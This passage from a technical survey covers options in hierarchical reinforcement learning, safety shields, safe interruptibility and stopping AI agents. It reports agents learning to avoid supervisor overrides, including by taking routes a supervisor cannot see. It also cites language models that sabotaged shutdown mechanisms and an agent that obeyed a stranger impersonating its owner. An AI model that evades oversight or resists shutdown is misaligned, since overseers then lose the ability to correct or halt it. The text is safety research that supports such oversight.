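A designer could instead end the option at the fork and add two others, "cross the yard" and "go around the yard", so that the log shows which one the agent chose. This works only for hazards that the designer knows about, and an option boundary at every possible hazard would make the log long again. Lengthening options shortens the log but puts more commands behind each entry. STAC, for example, more than doubled that number. For the yard, the simplest remedy is to record the agent's position at every step alongside the option, so that a program can compare the route with a map.

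### What people can predict and correct

Few studies test whether describing an agent's subgoals helps people understand it, and none of those below used options learned from reward. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking participants to predict either the agent's next action or its current subgoal, rather than relying on their own sense of understanding. The two tests can give very different results. A participant who reads "go to the depot" can name the delivery agent's subgoal but can't predict from that description that the fifth step leads into the yard.

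*HiBRIDGE* (2026) studies a robot that takes part in group conversations and makes decisions at several levels, without using options. Twenty people each compared hierarchical and flat explanations of the same behaviour side by side four times, and could prefer one, both or neither. They chose the hierarchical explanation in 45 of the 80 comparisons. But they predicted what the robot would do next no more accurately with either kind of explanation than with none. A sample of this size could miss a small benefit, but the result is a reason not to treat preference as evidence of understanding.

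Sakai and colleagues tested their subgoal explanations on 60 people, who watched an agent fetch a key, pass through a door and reach a goal. Participants rated the subgoals higher than explanations built the same way from random steps on the route. The subgoals averaged 3.38 out of 5 on whether participants felt they could predict the route. In a second experiment, explanations of why the agent took its next action scored above 4 for how well people understood the reason. These ratings do not show whether participants would have predicted correctly. Overall ratings correlated strongly with feeling able to predict the route (0.74) and hardly at all with brevity (0.08), which shows what people wanted from an explanation. Sakai and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to understand the whole process should see every step.

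In *Why?* (2021), ten people used a tool that displays an agent's subgoal next to its trajectory. All ten found both helpful. One participant liked the subgoal because it was easy to check against the trajectory, and the same check would expose the delivery agent.

Studies in which people correct a robot come closer to practical use. The robot in *RT-H* (2024) displays a short phrase for the movement it is about to make, and a person can press a key and type a different one. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), a spoken command temporarily replaces the skill that the robot's high-level policy chose. Both systems save the corrections and use them to retrain the level that chooses the phrase or skill. The corrections work because the lower level has learned to do what the words describe, and they would be of little use with DeepThinkVLA.

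In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the robot checks after each subgoal whether it succeeded, and a person who sees a failure can say what to change, for example "grasp the cup from the top". The subgoal of grasping the cup was already right, and the person had to watch the robot's movements to see what was wrong.

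## Safety limits on whole options

An agent that chooses among options makes fewer decisions than one that chooses every movement, so a designer has fewer decisions to check. The delivery agent, for example, chooses only "go to the depot", but then crosses a yard it must not enter. A designer can keep it out by limiting which options exist, where each may start, which ones the policy over options may choose, and where each must stop.

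| Limit | What it guarantees | What the intra-option policy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Leave an option out of the set | The agent never selects that option | Produce the same behaviour inside another option |
| Shrink an initiation set | The option never starts in the excluded states | Enter those states after starting elsewhere |
| Restrict the policy over options | The agent never, or rarely, selects an option judged unsafe | Take any action until the option stops |
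| Set β = 1 in chosen states | The option ends on arrival in those states | Reach them in the first place |

### Removing choices

Deleting the option "cross the yard" does not stop an agent from crossing the yard if the learned policy for another option, "go to the depot", takes the short route across it, or if the agent can also choose primitive actions one at a time. A designer can therefore rely on deleting an option to limit behaviour only if they know what the remaining options do.

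Excluding the yard from the initiation set of "go to the depot" doesn't help either, because the robot starts that option outside the yard. Setting β = 1 in the yard stops the option only after the robot has entered, because termination is checked after each action. The designer could make the option stop in the cells next to the yard, but the policy over options might then pick the same option again, so the designer must also remove those cells from its initiation set. If the floor is as slippery as in the four-rooms example, a robot beside the yard can still slide into it.

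Klissarov and colleagues note that each part of an option can be a neural network or ordinary code. A designer can inspect an initiation set written as code, but a learned one may wrongly include a dangerous state.

Any limit on an agent's choices also has to take effect before failure becomes unavoidable. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) defines a failure set for robots as a set of states from which every available option ends inside the same set. For example, once a robot has knocked a glass off the table, all its options end with a broken glass, so restricting its choices can no longer help.

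### Entry conditions, exit conditions and a deadline

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these limits. Each option has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a required probability of reaching an exit in time. Whichever exit state an option reaches, the same options must be available next. If an option runs out of time, the whole system stops.

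Their main theorem concerns a simplified model of the task, in which each option either succeeds with its required probability or fails. If every real option meets its requirement from every one of its entry states, the real system completes the task at least as often as the model predicts. For example, if a plan crosses five rooms and each crossing succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If the option for one room succeeds with probability only 0.97, the guarantee falls to about 93%.

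The designer has to check the requirement by running each learned policy many times, which gives only an estimate. If 300 runs from one entry state produced no failures, the designer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate from that state is below about 1%.

The theorem covers reaching the exit, so the route matters only if a hazard along it keeps the agent from getting there. In the labyrinth that Neary and colleagues use as an example, some rooms contain lava, and touching it fails the task, so a high success rate implies that the agent avoids lava. The delivery agent can cross the yard and still reach the depot, so an option that crosses the yard every time could meet its requirement perfectly.

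### The safety of a whole option

Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS) takes the route into account. It extends a method for single actions from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023). The designer writes safety rules as a logic program whose facts can have probabilities. Suppose a car's sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating then has a step safety of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

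This looks only one step ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light, which is safe at that moment but may leave too little room to brake when the light turns red. POS therefore defines the safety of an option, S(s,o), as the expected product of its step safeties:

S(s,o) = E[ safe₁ × safe₂ × … × safeₖ ]

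Here k is the number of steps the option lasts, and the average covers all the ways the option could unfold from state s. A run contributes 0 if any of its steps is certain to break a rule. For example, if a rule forbids entering the yard, a "go to the depot" option that always crosses the yard has a safety of 0.

Multiplying the step safeties assumes that, given the states and actions, each step's safety is independent of the others'. A hidden common cause, such as worn brakes, would break this assumption. Failures would then tend to occur in the same runs, and the product would underestimate the fraction of runs with no failures.

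The agent can compute S one step at a time, as it does for option values:

S(s,o) = Σₐ π(a|s) safe(s,a) Σ p(s′|s,a) [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) S(s′,o) ]

The bracket has the same form as the value on arrival, U, but with 1 in place of the reselection value V, so nothing that happens after an option stops can lower its safety. An option that ends with a car speeding towards a wall ten metres away could therefore have a safety of 1, even if every option available at that point leads to a crash.

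### Working through the recursion

Suppose that every step has a safety of 0.99 and β is the same in every state. S is then the same everywhere too, and the recursion becomes

S = 0.99 [β + (1 − β)S], so S = 0.99β / (1 − 0.99(1 − β))

With β = 0.1, the option lasts 10 steps on average and S = 0.099/0.109, or about 0.91. With β = 0.02, it lasts 50 steps on average and S = 0.0198/0.0298, or about 0.66.

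For options in general, the paper proves that the recursion has exactly one solution if every run of the option ends within some maximum number of steps, N. The proof starts from two arbitrary guesses for S and applies the recursion to both. The stopping terms are identical and cancel, so the results can differ only through runs in which the option continues. After k applications, the difference is at most the original difference times the probability that the option lasts more than k steps. After N applications, this is zero, so every starting guess leads to the same answer.

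A constant β below 1 breaks this assumption, because a run can then have any length. The equation in the example still has a single solution, since each application multiplies the error by 0.99(1 − β), which is 0.891 for β = 0.1 and about 0.970 for β = 0.02. The error approaches zero but doesn't reach it in a fixed number of applications. In general, though, a single solution requires some limit on duration, because if an option never stops and every step is perfectly safe, the recursion reduces to S = S, which any number satisfies.

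### Why short options look safer

The two options in the example are equally risky per step, but POS treats the shorter one as much safer because POS counts everything after an option stops as fully safe. If the policy over options would otherwise choose each option 50% of the time, the shield makes it choose the short one 58% of the time and the long one 42%.

Splitting a long trip into short options leaves its safety unchanged. If each step is safe with probability 0.99, a trip of exactly 50 steps has a safety of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, whether the agent covers it with one option or with five options of ten steps each. Training may partly cancel the shield's effect if the agent learns to give the long option a higher probability before the shield acts.

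To compare the options fairly, the designer could replace the 1 in the recursion with the safety of whatever the agent does next, up to some fixed horizon. But the safety of each option would then depend on the policy over options and would change as the agent updated that policy. With the existing definition, S depends only on the option and the environment, so the agent can learn it from data collected under any policy over options.

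The same bias would affect an agent that used S to train its termination functions. Because S is never above 1, raising β in any state never lowers S. Training β to increase S would therefore add to the pressure that already makes learned options collapse to single steps. POS avoids this problem by taking the options as given.

### Learning safety and reweighting the choices

Computing the recursion exactly requires the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't have. It instead trains a safety critic, a table or neural network that estimates S, from one step of experience at a time:

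target = safe(s,a) [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × estimate of S(s′,o) ]

Suppose a step has a safety of 0.99, β is 0.1 in the new state, and the critic estimates the safety of continuing from there at 0.80. The target is 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.80), or about 0.81. If the old estimate was 0.90 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is about 0.89. Over many runs, a danger at the end of an option lowers the estimates for the states that lead to it.

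When the agent has to choose an option, the shield reweights the probabilities as an interest function does, with the estimated safety in place of the interest:

new probability of o in s ∝ S(s,o) μ(o|s)

Suppose the delivery agent can choose between "cross the yard", with a safety of 0.05, and "go around the yard", with a safety of 0.95. It would normally pick them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The shield multiplies each probability by the option's safety, which gives 0.04 and 0.19, then rescales these to about 17% and 83%. The chance that the chosen option is safe rises from 23% to 79%.

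Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of reweighting never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the safety estimates it uses. But the agent still crosses the yard about one time in six. Older shields reject any action they classify as unsafe, which gives a firmer guarantee when the classification is right. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rejecting actions this way limits exploration.

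The reweighting depends only on the options' relative safety. If both had a safety of 0.01, their probabilities would stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent would still choose one of two very dangerous options. A designer could require a minimum safety for any option to start, which would turn the critic into a learned initiation set. The agent would then need a safe default for states where no option meets the minimum.

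### Tests in LogiCity

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* tests the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent must travel from a fixed start to a fixed goal and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. It has four options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. An episode ends if the agent breaks a safety rule.

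The large map has 43 × 43 cells and also a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route needs a long detour. The stochastic map has 23 × 23 cells and no military zone, but at each step the agent has a 30% chance of being forced to repeat its previous movement. An agent that tries to turn just in front of the pedestrians may therefore run into them.

Every method was trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. One version of POS used a critic trained beforehand, and another learned the critic online, alongside the policy. The table shows how many fewer violations each version of POS had during training than the other methods. The Lagrangian method adjusts a penalty during training to keep violations below a chosen limit.

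| Map | Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic learned online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without a shield | near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options with a Lagrangian penalty | near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options with a Lagrangian penalty | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options with a fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic | Primitive actions with a one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

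POS also learned a nearly optimal route on both maps. Apart from POS, only the two methods in the table consistently reached the goal on the large map. The agent with a one-step shield had few violations there, but it never learned to reach the goal, so its low count is weak evidence of how safely it could do the task. The stochastic map gives a better comparison because both agents succeeded. POS had far fewer violations there, probably because it could reject a whole street before entering it, while the one-step shield reacted only when a pedestrian was in the next cell.

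An 83% reduction can still leave many violations. The Lagrangian agent averaged 773 violations in three tuning runs on the large map, so the online version of POS may have had around 130. The online version learns which options are dangerous while using them. Training the critic beforehand nearly eliminates violations during policy training, but someone must first collect its training data in a simulator or with some other form of protection.

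### What the tests take for granted

The experimenters gave the agent its options, and each one had a bounded duration because it ended at an intersection or at the end of the episode. They also assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. These two assumptions matter more for long options, since errors in step safety compound with each step. If the rules give each step a safety of 0.99 but the true figure is 0.97, the calculated safety of a 20-step option is 0.82 when its true safety is 0.54.

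The agent could select any option in any state, so initiation sets played no part in the results. School time stayed the same throughout each episode, so the tests don't show how the method would cope if pedestrians arrived midway through an option and made it unsafe. The shield acts only when the agent chooses an option and leaves the intra-option policy unchanged. A robot that has started down a clear street would therefore need some other mechanism to stop for a child who runs into the road.

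### Penalising unpredictable outcomes

An earlier method puts safety into the intra-option policies and needs no rules. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, treat unpredictable results as a sign of danger. They use the critic's prediction error δ, the difference between an action's estimated value and the reward plus discounted value that follows it. The agent maximises

Q(s,o) − ψ E[δ²]

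where ψ sets how strongly it avoids surprises. Their derivation changes how the agent learns its intra-option policies but leaves the termination gradient as it was. They assume that each option is responsible for its own safety, so when one ends, the agent can simply choose the next by value. Every option is available in every state.

They first tested this on a four-room floor with a patch of ice. Ordinary cells gave a reward of 0, the goal gave 50, and each icy cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15. The average reward on the ice was also 0, so an ordinary option-critic agent had no reason to avoid it. Even with a perfect value estimate, a step onto the ice has an average squared error of about 75, so the penalty at ψ = 0.05 is about 3.75. Over 200 training trials, the total reward of the agent with the penalty varied less, and in 80 test trials it visited the ice less often.

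They also trained agents on three Atari games, with a deliberation cost of 0.02 in every case. The table gives average scores over 100 games.

| Game | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.05 | ψ = 0.10 | ψ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 2,285 | 2,481 | 2,711 | 2,290 |
| Amidar | 761 | 569 | 925 | 459 |
| Q*bert | 16,881 | 17,642 | 14,490 | 298 |

A suitable ψ raised the score in each game, although the gain in Q*bert was small compared with the variation between games. A large ψ made the agent so cautious that it hardly scored in Q*bert. These scores show that avoiding surprises can help an agent perform well, but they do not measure how often the agent did something harmful.

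Harm can also be perfectly predictable. The delivery agent receives the same reward every time it crosses the yard, so a trained critic has no prediction error there and the penalty is zero. The method would also discourage a harmless action with a variable reward. The penalty in the derivation applies only to the state and option at the start of an episode, and Jain and colleagues suggest extending it to the rest of the route. They also propose studying options that can each start only in some states.

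### Checking safety at every step

Hand-designed driving options combine limits on when an option can start and stop with checks while it runs. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) describes options for driving on a simulated three-lane highway. The car can speed up or slow down by 2 m/s, change lanes left or right, maintain its speed and position, or use an emergency option that slows it as quickly as the safety limits allow.

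Every option except the emergency one can start only if its manoeuvre is predicted to be safe. The options that change speed or lane also stop as soon as the manoeuvre is no longer predicted to be safe, even if it is unfinished. The emergency option is always available, so the car always has at least one option. The emergency and maintain options each last one step, so the car can choose again immediately afterwards.

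The safety test checks whether the following car could stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. If both can brake at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 90 metres to stop, and a car ahead travelling at 25 m/s needs 62.5. The gap must therefore exceed 27.5 metres plus a safety margin. To test a lane change, the program treats the car as already in its new position and leaves all other traffic where it is. This prediction is crude, but the program repeats it at every step with new observations. The option's policy must also keep each action within limits derived from the same braking rule.

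De Cooman and Suykens trained ten policies for each design, and none of them caused a crash during training or evaluation. The policies without options chose continuous changes of speed and position at every step, within the same limits, and they didn't cause crashes either. The result therefore supports the limits on individual actions, but doesn't show that options made driving safer. Options did make lane changes more consistent, at about five seconds each, while the policies without options often changed lanes too abruptly. A hybrid design that chose a speed at every step and used options only for lane changes earned the highest average reward, but took about 30% longer to train than the design without options.

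*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni et al., 2025) proves a safety guarantee for a similar arrangement with many vehicles. Each option has an initiation set, a set of target states and a maximum duration, and its actions must satisfy a control barrier function at every moment. This function, b, is zero or positive in safe states, and the limit on how fast it may fall tightens as it approaches zero. For the delivery agent, b could be the distance to the yard in metres, shrinking by at most b/2 per second. The agent could approach at up to 2 m/s from 4 metres away, but at only 0.5 m/s from 1 metre away, so it would never cross the boundary. The learned policy decides how to move within these limits.

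The guarantee requires that the vehicles start in safe states, that the program has an accurate model of how they move, and that some permitted action always satisfies the limits. Ahmad and colleagues report success and safety rates of at least 95% in simulated traffic. Some runs therefore failed, but a vehicle could fail by stalling or running out of time without breaking the limits, so the rates alone don't show whether the guarantee held.

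Repeated checks can also make options less reliable as units of behaviour, because the agent may abandon a manoeuvre at each new prediction. When De Cooman and Suykens let the policy over options interrupt options for reasons other than safety, the car frequently abandoned lane changes partway. They suggest adding a deliberation cost for such interruptions. The cost would have to exclude safety stops, because a car penalised for abandoning a lane change might finish one that has become dangerous.

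## Stopping an option from outside

The checks on lane changes are part of the car's own program, and they cover only the dangers its designers foresaw. A person watching an agent may need to stop it for other reasons. An active option can be cut short or followed by a check in three ways:

- The agent switches because another option has a higher value, as in the interruption theorem.
- A supervisor waits for the option to end, then decides whether the agent may start another.
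- A supervisor overrides the agent partway through the option, and a different policy controls it until the supervisor hands control back.

Researchers use "interruption" both for an agent's own decision to switch options and for a supervisor's override. An agent with correct value estimates switches only when this raises its expected reward, so the delivery agent will not leave the forbidden yard while crossing it has the higher expected reward. A supervisor's override usually lowers the reward, which gives a learning agent a reason to avoid being overridden.

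### How long a supervisor has to wait

With a constant termination probability β, the expected time left in an option is always 1/β steps, so a supervisor who waits for the option to end waits that long on average. Longer options need fewer reviews but respond more slowly.

| β | Reviews in 1,000 steps | Average wait | Wait exceeded about one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 steps | 4 steps |
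| 0.1 | 100 | 10 steps | 28 steps |
| 0.02 | 20 | 50 steps | 148 steps |

Options of fixed length are easier to supervise. If every option lasts exactly 10 steps, 1,000 steps still include 100 reviews, but a request made at a random moment waits only 5.5 steps on average and never more than 10. With a constant β, a random request is more likely to arrive during one of the longer options, so it waits longer on average.

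A time limit also caps the supervisor's wait. With β = 0.02 and a limit of 10 steps, options last about 9 steps on average, so the supervisor has about 109 reviews in 1,000 steps instead of 20.

Even a short wait for an option to end can make an intervention too late. The delivery agent is in the yard from the fifth to the eighth step of its trip, and its option ends at the depot on the twelfth. A supervisor who sees the agent enter the yard and waits for the option to end gets control after the agent has left. Limiting the option to 10 steps would still give the supervisor control too late.

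### Why a learner might avoid being stopped

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the hard part of using a kill switch is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it, since installing the switch is not technically difficult.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. When it rains, which is half of the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. Ignoring walking time, going outside therefore yields an average reward of 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer considers the outdoor work more important and never meant the shutdown as a penalty.

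Orseau and Armstrong propose making the override a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. For example, the robot could drive itself indoors when it receives a signal. Their scheme has three parts:

- An initiation function I(s), between 0 and 1, determines whether an override should start. It might equal 1 when an operator sends a signal or a sensor detects a cliff edge.
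- A number θ, also between 0 and 1, scales the probability that the override takes effect.
- An imposed policy, π_INT, picks the actions during the override.

At each step, the probability of action a is

θI(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a|s)

where π is the agent's own policy. Suppose the delivery agent would step into the yard with probability 0.8, and the imposed policy is to stand still. If the operator's signal sets I to 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent steps into the yard with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

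Orseau and Armstrong note that their interruption scheme resembles the options framework. The initiation function I corresponds to the initiation set, and the imposed policy to the intra-option policy. Nothing corresponds to the termination probability β, because the agent draws again at every step, with probability θ, whether to follow the imposed policy. I and θ describe how the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, not how likely anyone is to press it.

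An agent is safely interruptible if it learns, despite repeated overrides, to act as well as it could if nobody ever overrode it again. Maximising reward with the overrides included does not achieve this. In one example, an agent can stay in its first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second state for a reward of 1. It normally earns another 1 in the second state, but an override there forces an action that earns 0. With γ = 0.5 and no overrides, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If at least half of the visits to the second state lead to an override, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the agent stays in the first state, where nobody overrides it.

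### Why Q-learning qualifies and SARSA does not

Q-learning and SARSA differ in how they value the state s′ that follows an action. Each moves its old estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)
- SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, the action the agent takes next)

Suppose the best action in s′ is worth 0.80 and the imposed action, standing still, is worth 0.20. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the Q-learning target is 0.72 whether or not a supervisor takes over in s′. The SARSA target is 0.72 when the agent acts for itself and 0.18 when the supervisor takes over. If the supervisor takes over half the time, the SARSA estimate settles at about 0.45, and the agent would prefer a detour worth 0.60 that avoids the supervisor.

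Orseau and Armstrong correct this by modifying SARSA to draw the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, even if the robot carried out a different action. They prove that this modified SARSA and Q-learning are safely interruptible, and that ordinary SARSA is not.

For SARSA, the difference depends on whether the update uses the action the agent would have chosen or the one it carried out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for safety problems, attributes the difference to whether a method is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this is the wrong distinction, because one on-policy form of SARSA ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning.

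Langlois and Everitt's analysis covers any mechanism that changes an agent's actions, including filters and physical damage. Methods that select policies by the total reward they earn, such as evolution strategies, give agents the strongest incentive to adapt to the mechanism. The agent may move towards places with less oversight, or change its policy so that it does not trigger the mechanism. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to get bad actions past a filter meant to block them. Learning that disregards overrides also has a drawback, because the agent does not learn to avoid damaging itself.

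### What the proofs leave open

The guarantee for Q-learning requires a finite MDP in which the agent can reach every state from every other and keeps trying every action in every state. An override that always worked could prevent this, so θ has to start below 1 and approach it over time. Orseau and Armstrong allow, for example, θ = 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. After four visits the override takes effect half of the time, and after 10,000 visits it does so 99% of the time. The agent draws again at every step, so a supervisor who keeps signalling will usually succeed soon, but a one-step delay could matter at a cliff edge.

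The proof assumes that the reward function is correct, and it covers what the agent learns in the limit, not how often it avoids the supervisor while learning. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker guarantee for an idealised planner that no computer could run. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safe. Scheduled stops are another open problem, because an agent that will be switched off at 2 a.m. every night should prepare for the shutdown rather than act as if it will never happen.

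A guarantee for one agent does not extend to several that learn in the same environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, but he is afraid to when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow so closely that Adam no longer dares to brake, although he still can. The researchers prove that agents can avoid such effects if they can detect overrides and leave the affected observations out of their learning.

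### Would an agent with options adapt?

These results concern agents that choose primitive actions. The following points about options are inferences from the update rules, not tested results.

Intra-option Q-learning should behave like ordinary Q-learning. Its target, r + γU(s′,o), contains only the reward, the agent's estimates and β, so the action taken in s′ does not affect it. But the β in the update must be the agent's own. If a programmer records each override as a normal stop and sets β = 1, the value of arriving at the half-open door with open-the-door active rises from 0.68 to 0.80 under a greedy policy over options. The agent would then overrate options that supervisors often cut short.

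Q-learning for SMDPs is more affected by outside intervention because it learns from the time an option actually took. Crossing the yard takes the delivery agent 12 steps and is worth 0.28, while going around is worth 0.19. If a supervisor holds the agent still for eight steps on every crossing, and those steps count as part of the option, the crossing is worth only 0.12. The agent then learns to go around, as the supervisor wanted. But it would prefer a 14-step route through a part of the yard that the supervisor can't see, which is worth 0.23.

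A safely interruptible agent would not look for the hidden route, but it would still try to cross the yard every time, because its reward favours crossing. The designer would have to correct the reward for the agent to learn to go around.

Option-critic is harder to classify. In its simplest version, the critic also uses U, so overrides do not enter its values directly, but they change which states the agent visits and therefore which parts of a shared neural network it updates most. A critic that learns from the rewards observed over many steps would assign lower values where overrides are common, and both the intra-option policies and β would adapt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which include option-critic, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

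Reviews between options could also change β. If each review takes 10 steps and γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the value of whatever follows by about 10%. With a reselection value of 0.75, each stop loses about 0.07, which affects learning in the same way as a deliberation cost. The agent would learn to stop less often, so the supervisor would conduct fewer reviews. A designer can avoid this by excluding review time when discounting the agent's rewards.

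### Handing control back

An override can also cause harm after it ends. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated drone. They added a termination function to Orseau and Armstrong's three parts, which gives the probability that the supervisor hands control back after a given number of steps. An override then has the same parts as an option, but the supervisor decides when it ends.

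The drone crosses a square 20 metres wide at 1.5 m/s, among ten slower aircraft, and ten times per second it chooses how sharply to turn. It tracks at most three aircraft, often with outdated information, and its destination is visible for only five of every 45 steps. It therefore needs memory, which a recurrent neural network provides by carrying a set of numbers from one step to the next. An agent without memory succeeded in only about 10% of flights, even with just three other aircraft.

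The researchers ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. The main tests used four kinds of supervisor and overrides of 10 or 20 steps, with 500 pairs of flights per setting. A "lost success" is a pair in which the drone failed with the override but succeeded without it. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of its end, to avoid attributing a supervisor's mistakes to the drone.

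An ordinary recurrent agent whose training had included overrides lost 23% of flights in this way. In 15% of pairs, it collided after the handback although the matching flight had no collision.

Part of the harm came from the drone's new position and part from its memory, which had kept updating while the network was not steering. To separate the two, the researchers copied the memory from the overridden flight into the matching undisturbed flight at the moment of handback. This left the drone's position unchanged but raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Altered memory changes the drone's next turns, which change what it observes and so alter its memory again. The disturbance can therefore outlast the override.

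The next table shows how the pattern of overrides affected the share of lost successes.

| Overrides in one flight | Total steps | Lost successes |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | 35% |

Three overrides of 10 steps did less harm than one of 20, even though they took more time in total, so the length of the longest unbroken override seems to matter most. These percentages are comparable only with each other, since a single 20-step override led to the loss of at most 30% of flights when the researchers compared supervisors, even when the supervisor steered towards other aircraft.

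Erasing the drone's memory at handback increased collisions, because it also erased useful information. Freezing or hiding the drone's observations during the override did not reliably help. Giving the network two more inputs worked better: whether a supervisor had replaced its last action, and which action the network had proposed. Three designs that used these inputs reduced the collision rate after handback to 4–6% and the rate of lost successes to 7–14%. In undisturbed flights, they performed about as well as the ordinary agent or better.

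In a smaller test, one person intervened once in each of 40 flights per design. Lost successes were about 65% with the ordinary agent and 21% to 25% with the new designs. The results were less consistent when a program took over as another aircraft came within two metres. When it did so every time, one of the new designs was hardly better than the ordinary agent. The main simulations were two-dimensional, and Conrad and colleagues say that more training runs would make the results more robust.

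The drone might also learn to avoid overrides, which the study did not test. During training, the researchers gave its policy no direct credit for actions it proposed but did not carry out. But the critic learned from the rewards of the whole flight, including the overridden steps, so by Langlois and Everitt's reasoning, its value estimates would reflect the overrides.

### What the agent should resume

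The drone has a single policy, so it continues with it after the handback. An agent with options must also determine whether the old option is still active.

A Markov option can continue from any state its policy covers, but the supervisor may have moved the robot to a state outside that set, for example out of sight of the charger it was docking with. A cautious rule is to treat the option as stopped whenever the supervisor hands back control, and let the policy over options choose again from the options that can start in the new state. This works only if the options have initiation sets.

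An option with a time limit needs a rule for whether its counter runs during the override. A language-model agent's written subgoal may be out of date after the override. The agent shows stale persistence if a person puts the cup in the cabinet during the override and the agent then writes KEEP after the subgoal "find a cup". Recording the override in the agent's text would give the model the kind of information that helped the drone.

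### When stopping the agent does not stop its effects

A robot that stands still has mostly stopped acting, but a software agent may already have sent orders and scheduled payments that no longer depend on it. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, Perez (2026) writes, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." Perez lists six places where someone could intervene.

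| Where the stop acts | Why it may be incomplete |
|---|---|
| The model's output | Other programs may still carry out earlier instructions |
| Connections to tools | The agent's program may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
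| The processors | Export controls cover acquiring chips, not operating them |
| The power supply | Outside effects remain, and records may be lost |

Different companies often control these places, so there may be no single company that can stop everything. An option called "book the trip" might reserve a hotel, schedule a payment for midnight and then end with β = 1. The agent has stopped, but the payment will still go out unless someone cancels it.

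*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that authorised overseers be able to stop either a single action or the agent's whole run. The system should also track work the agent has passed to other agents, and be able to resume safely if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Current guidance on AI agents calls for ways to pause, redirect and reverse an agent's actions, using controls the agent cannot tamper with.

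The law is less developed. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but it does not define that state. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

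Perez compares stopping an escalator with stopping a chemical plant. Pressing the stop button on an escalator is usually safe, but cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the accident the operators want to prevent, so they shut it down in a planned order. An agent halfway through moving records between two databases is more like the plant, since an abrupt stop could leave some records in both databases and others in neither.

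### Why β is not a stop button

The termination function is part of the agent. Training may have set it to increase reward, and the agent evaluates it using its own view of the state. A supervisor who types "stop now" to a HiPER agent changes the model's input, but the same model still decides whether to write SWITCH.

Perez cites experiments with 13 language models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Putting an instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a more realistic test that Perez also cites. Agents can also obey too easily. One shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

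A stop mechanism outside the model does not need the model's cooperation. A model's output has an effect only when another program carries it out, so an operator can block that program or withdraw its access to an account. The mechanism can also check who sent the stop command, for example by requiring a digital signature.

Forcing the termination probability β to 1 from outside is not enough, because the agent may pick the same option again. The mechanism must also block the agent's next choice or impose its own policy, such as standing still.

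### When to wait and when to override

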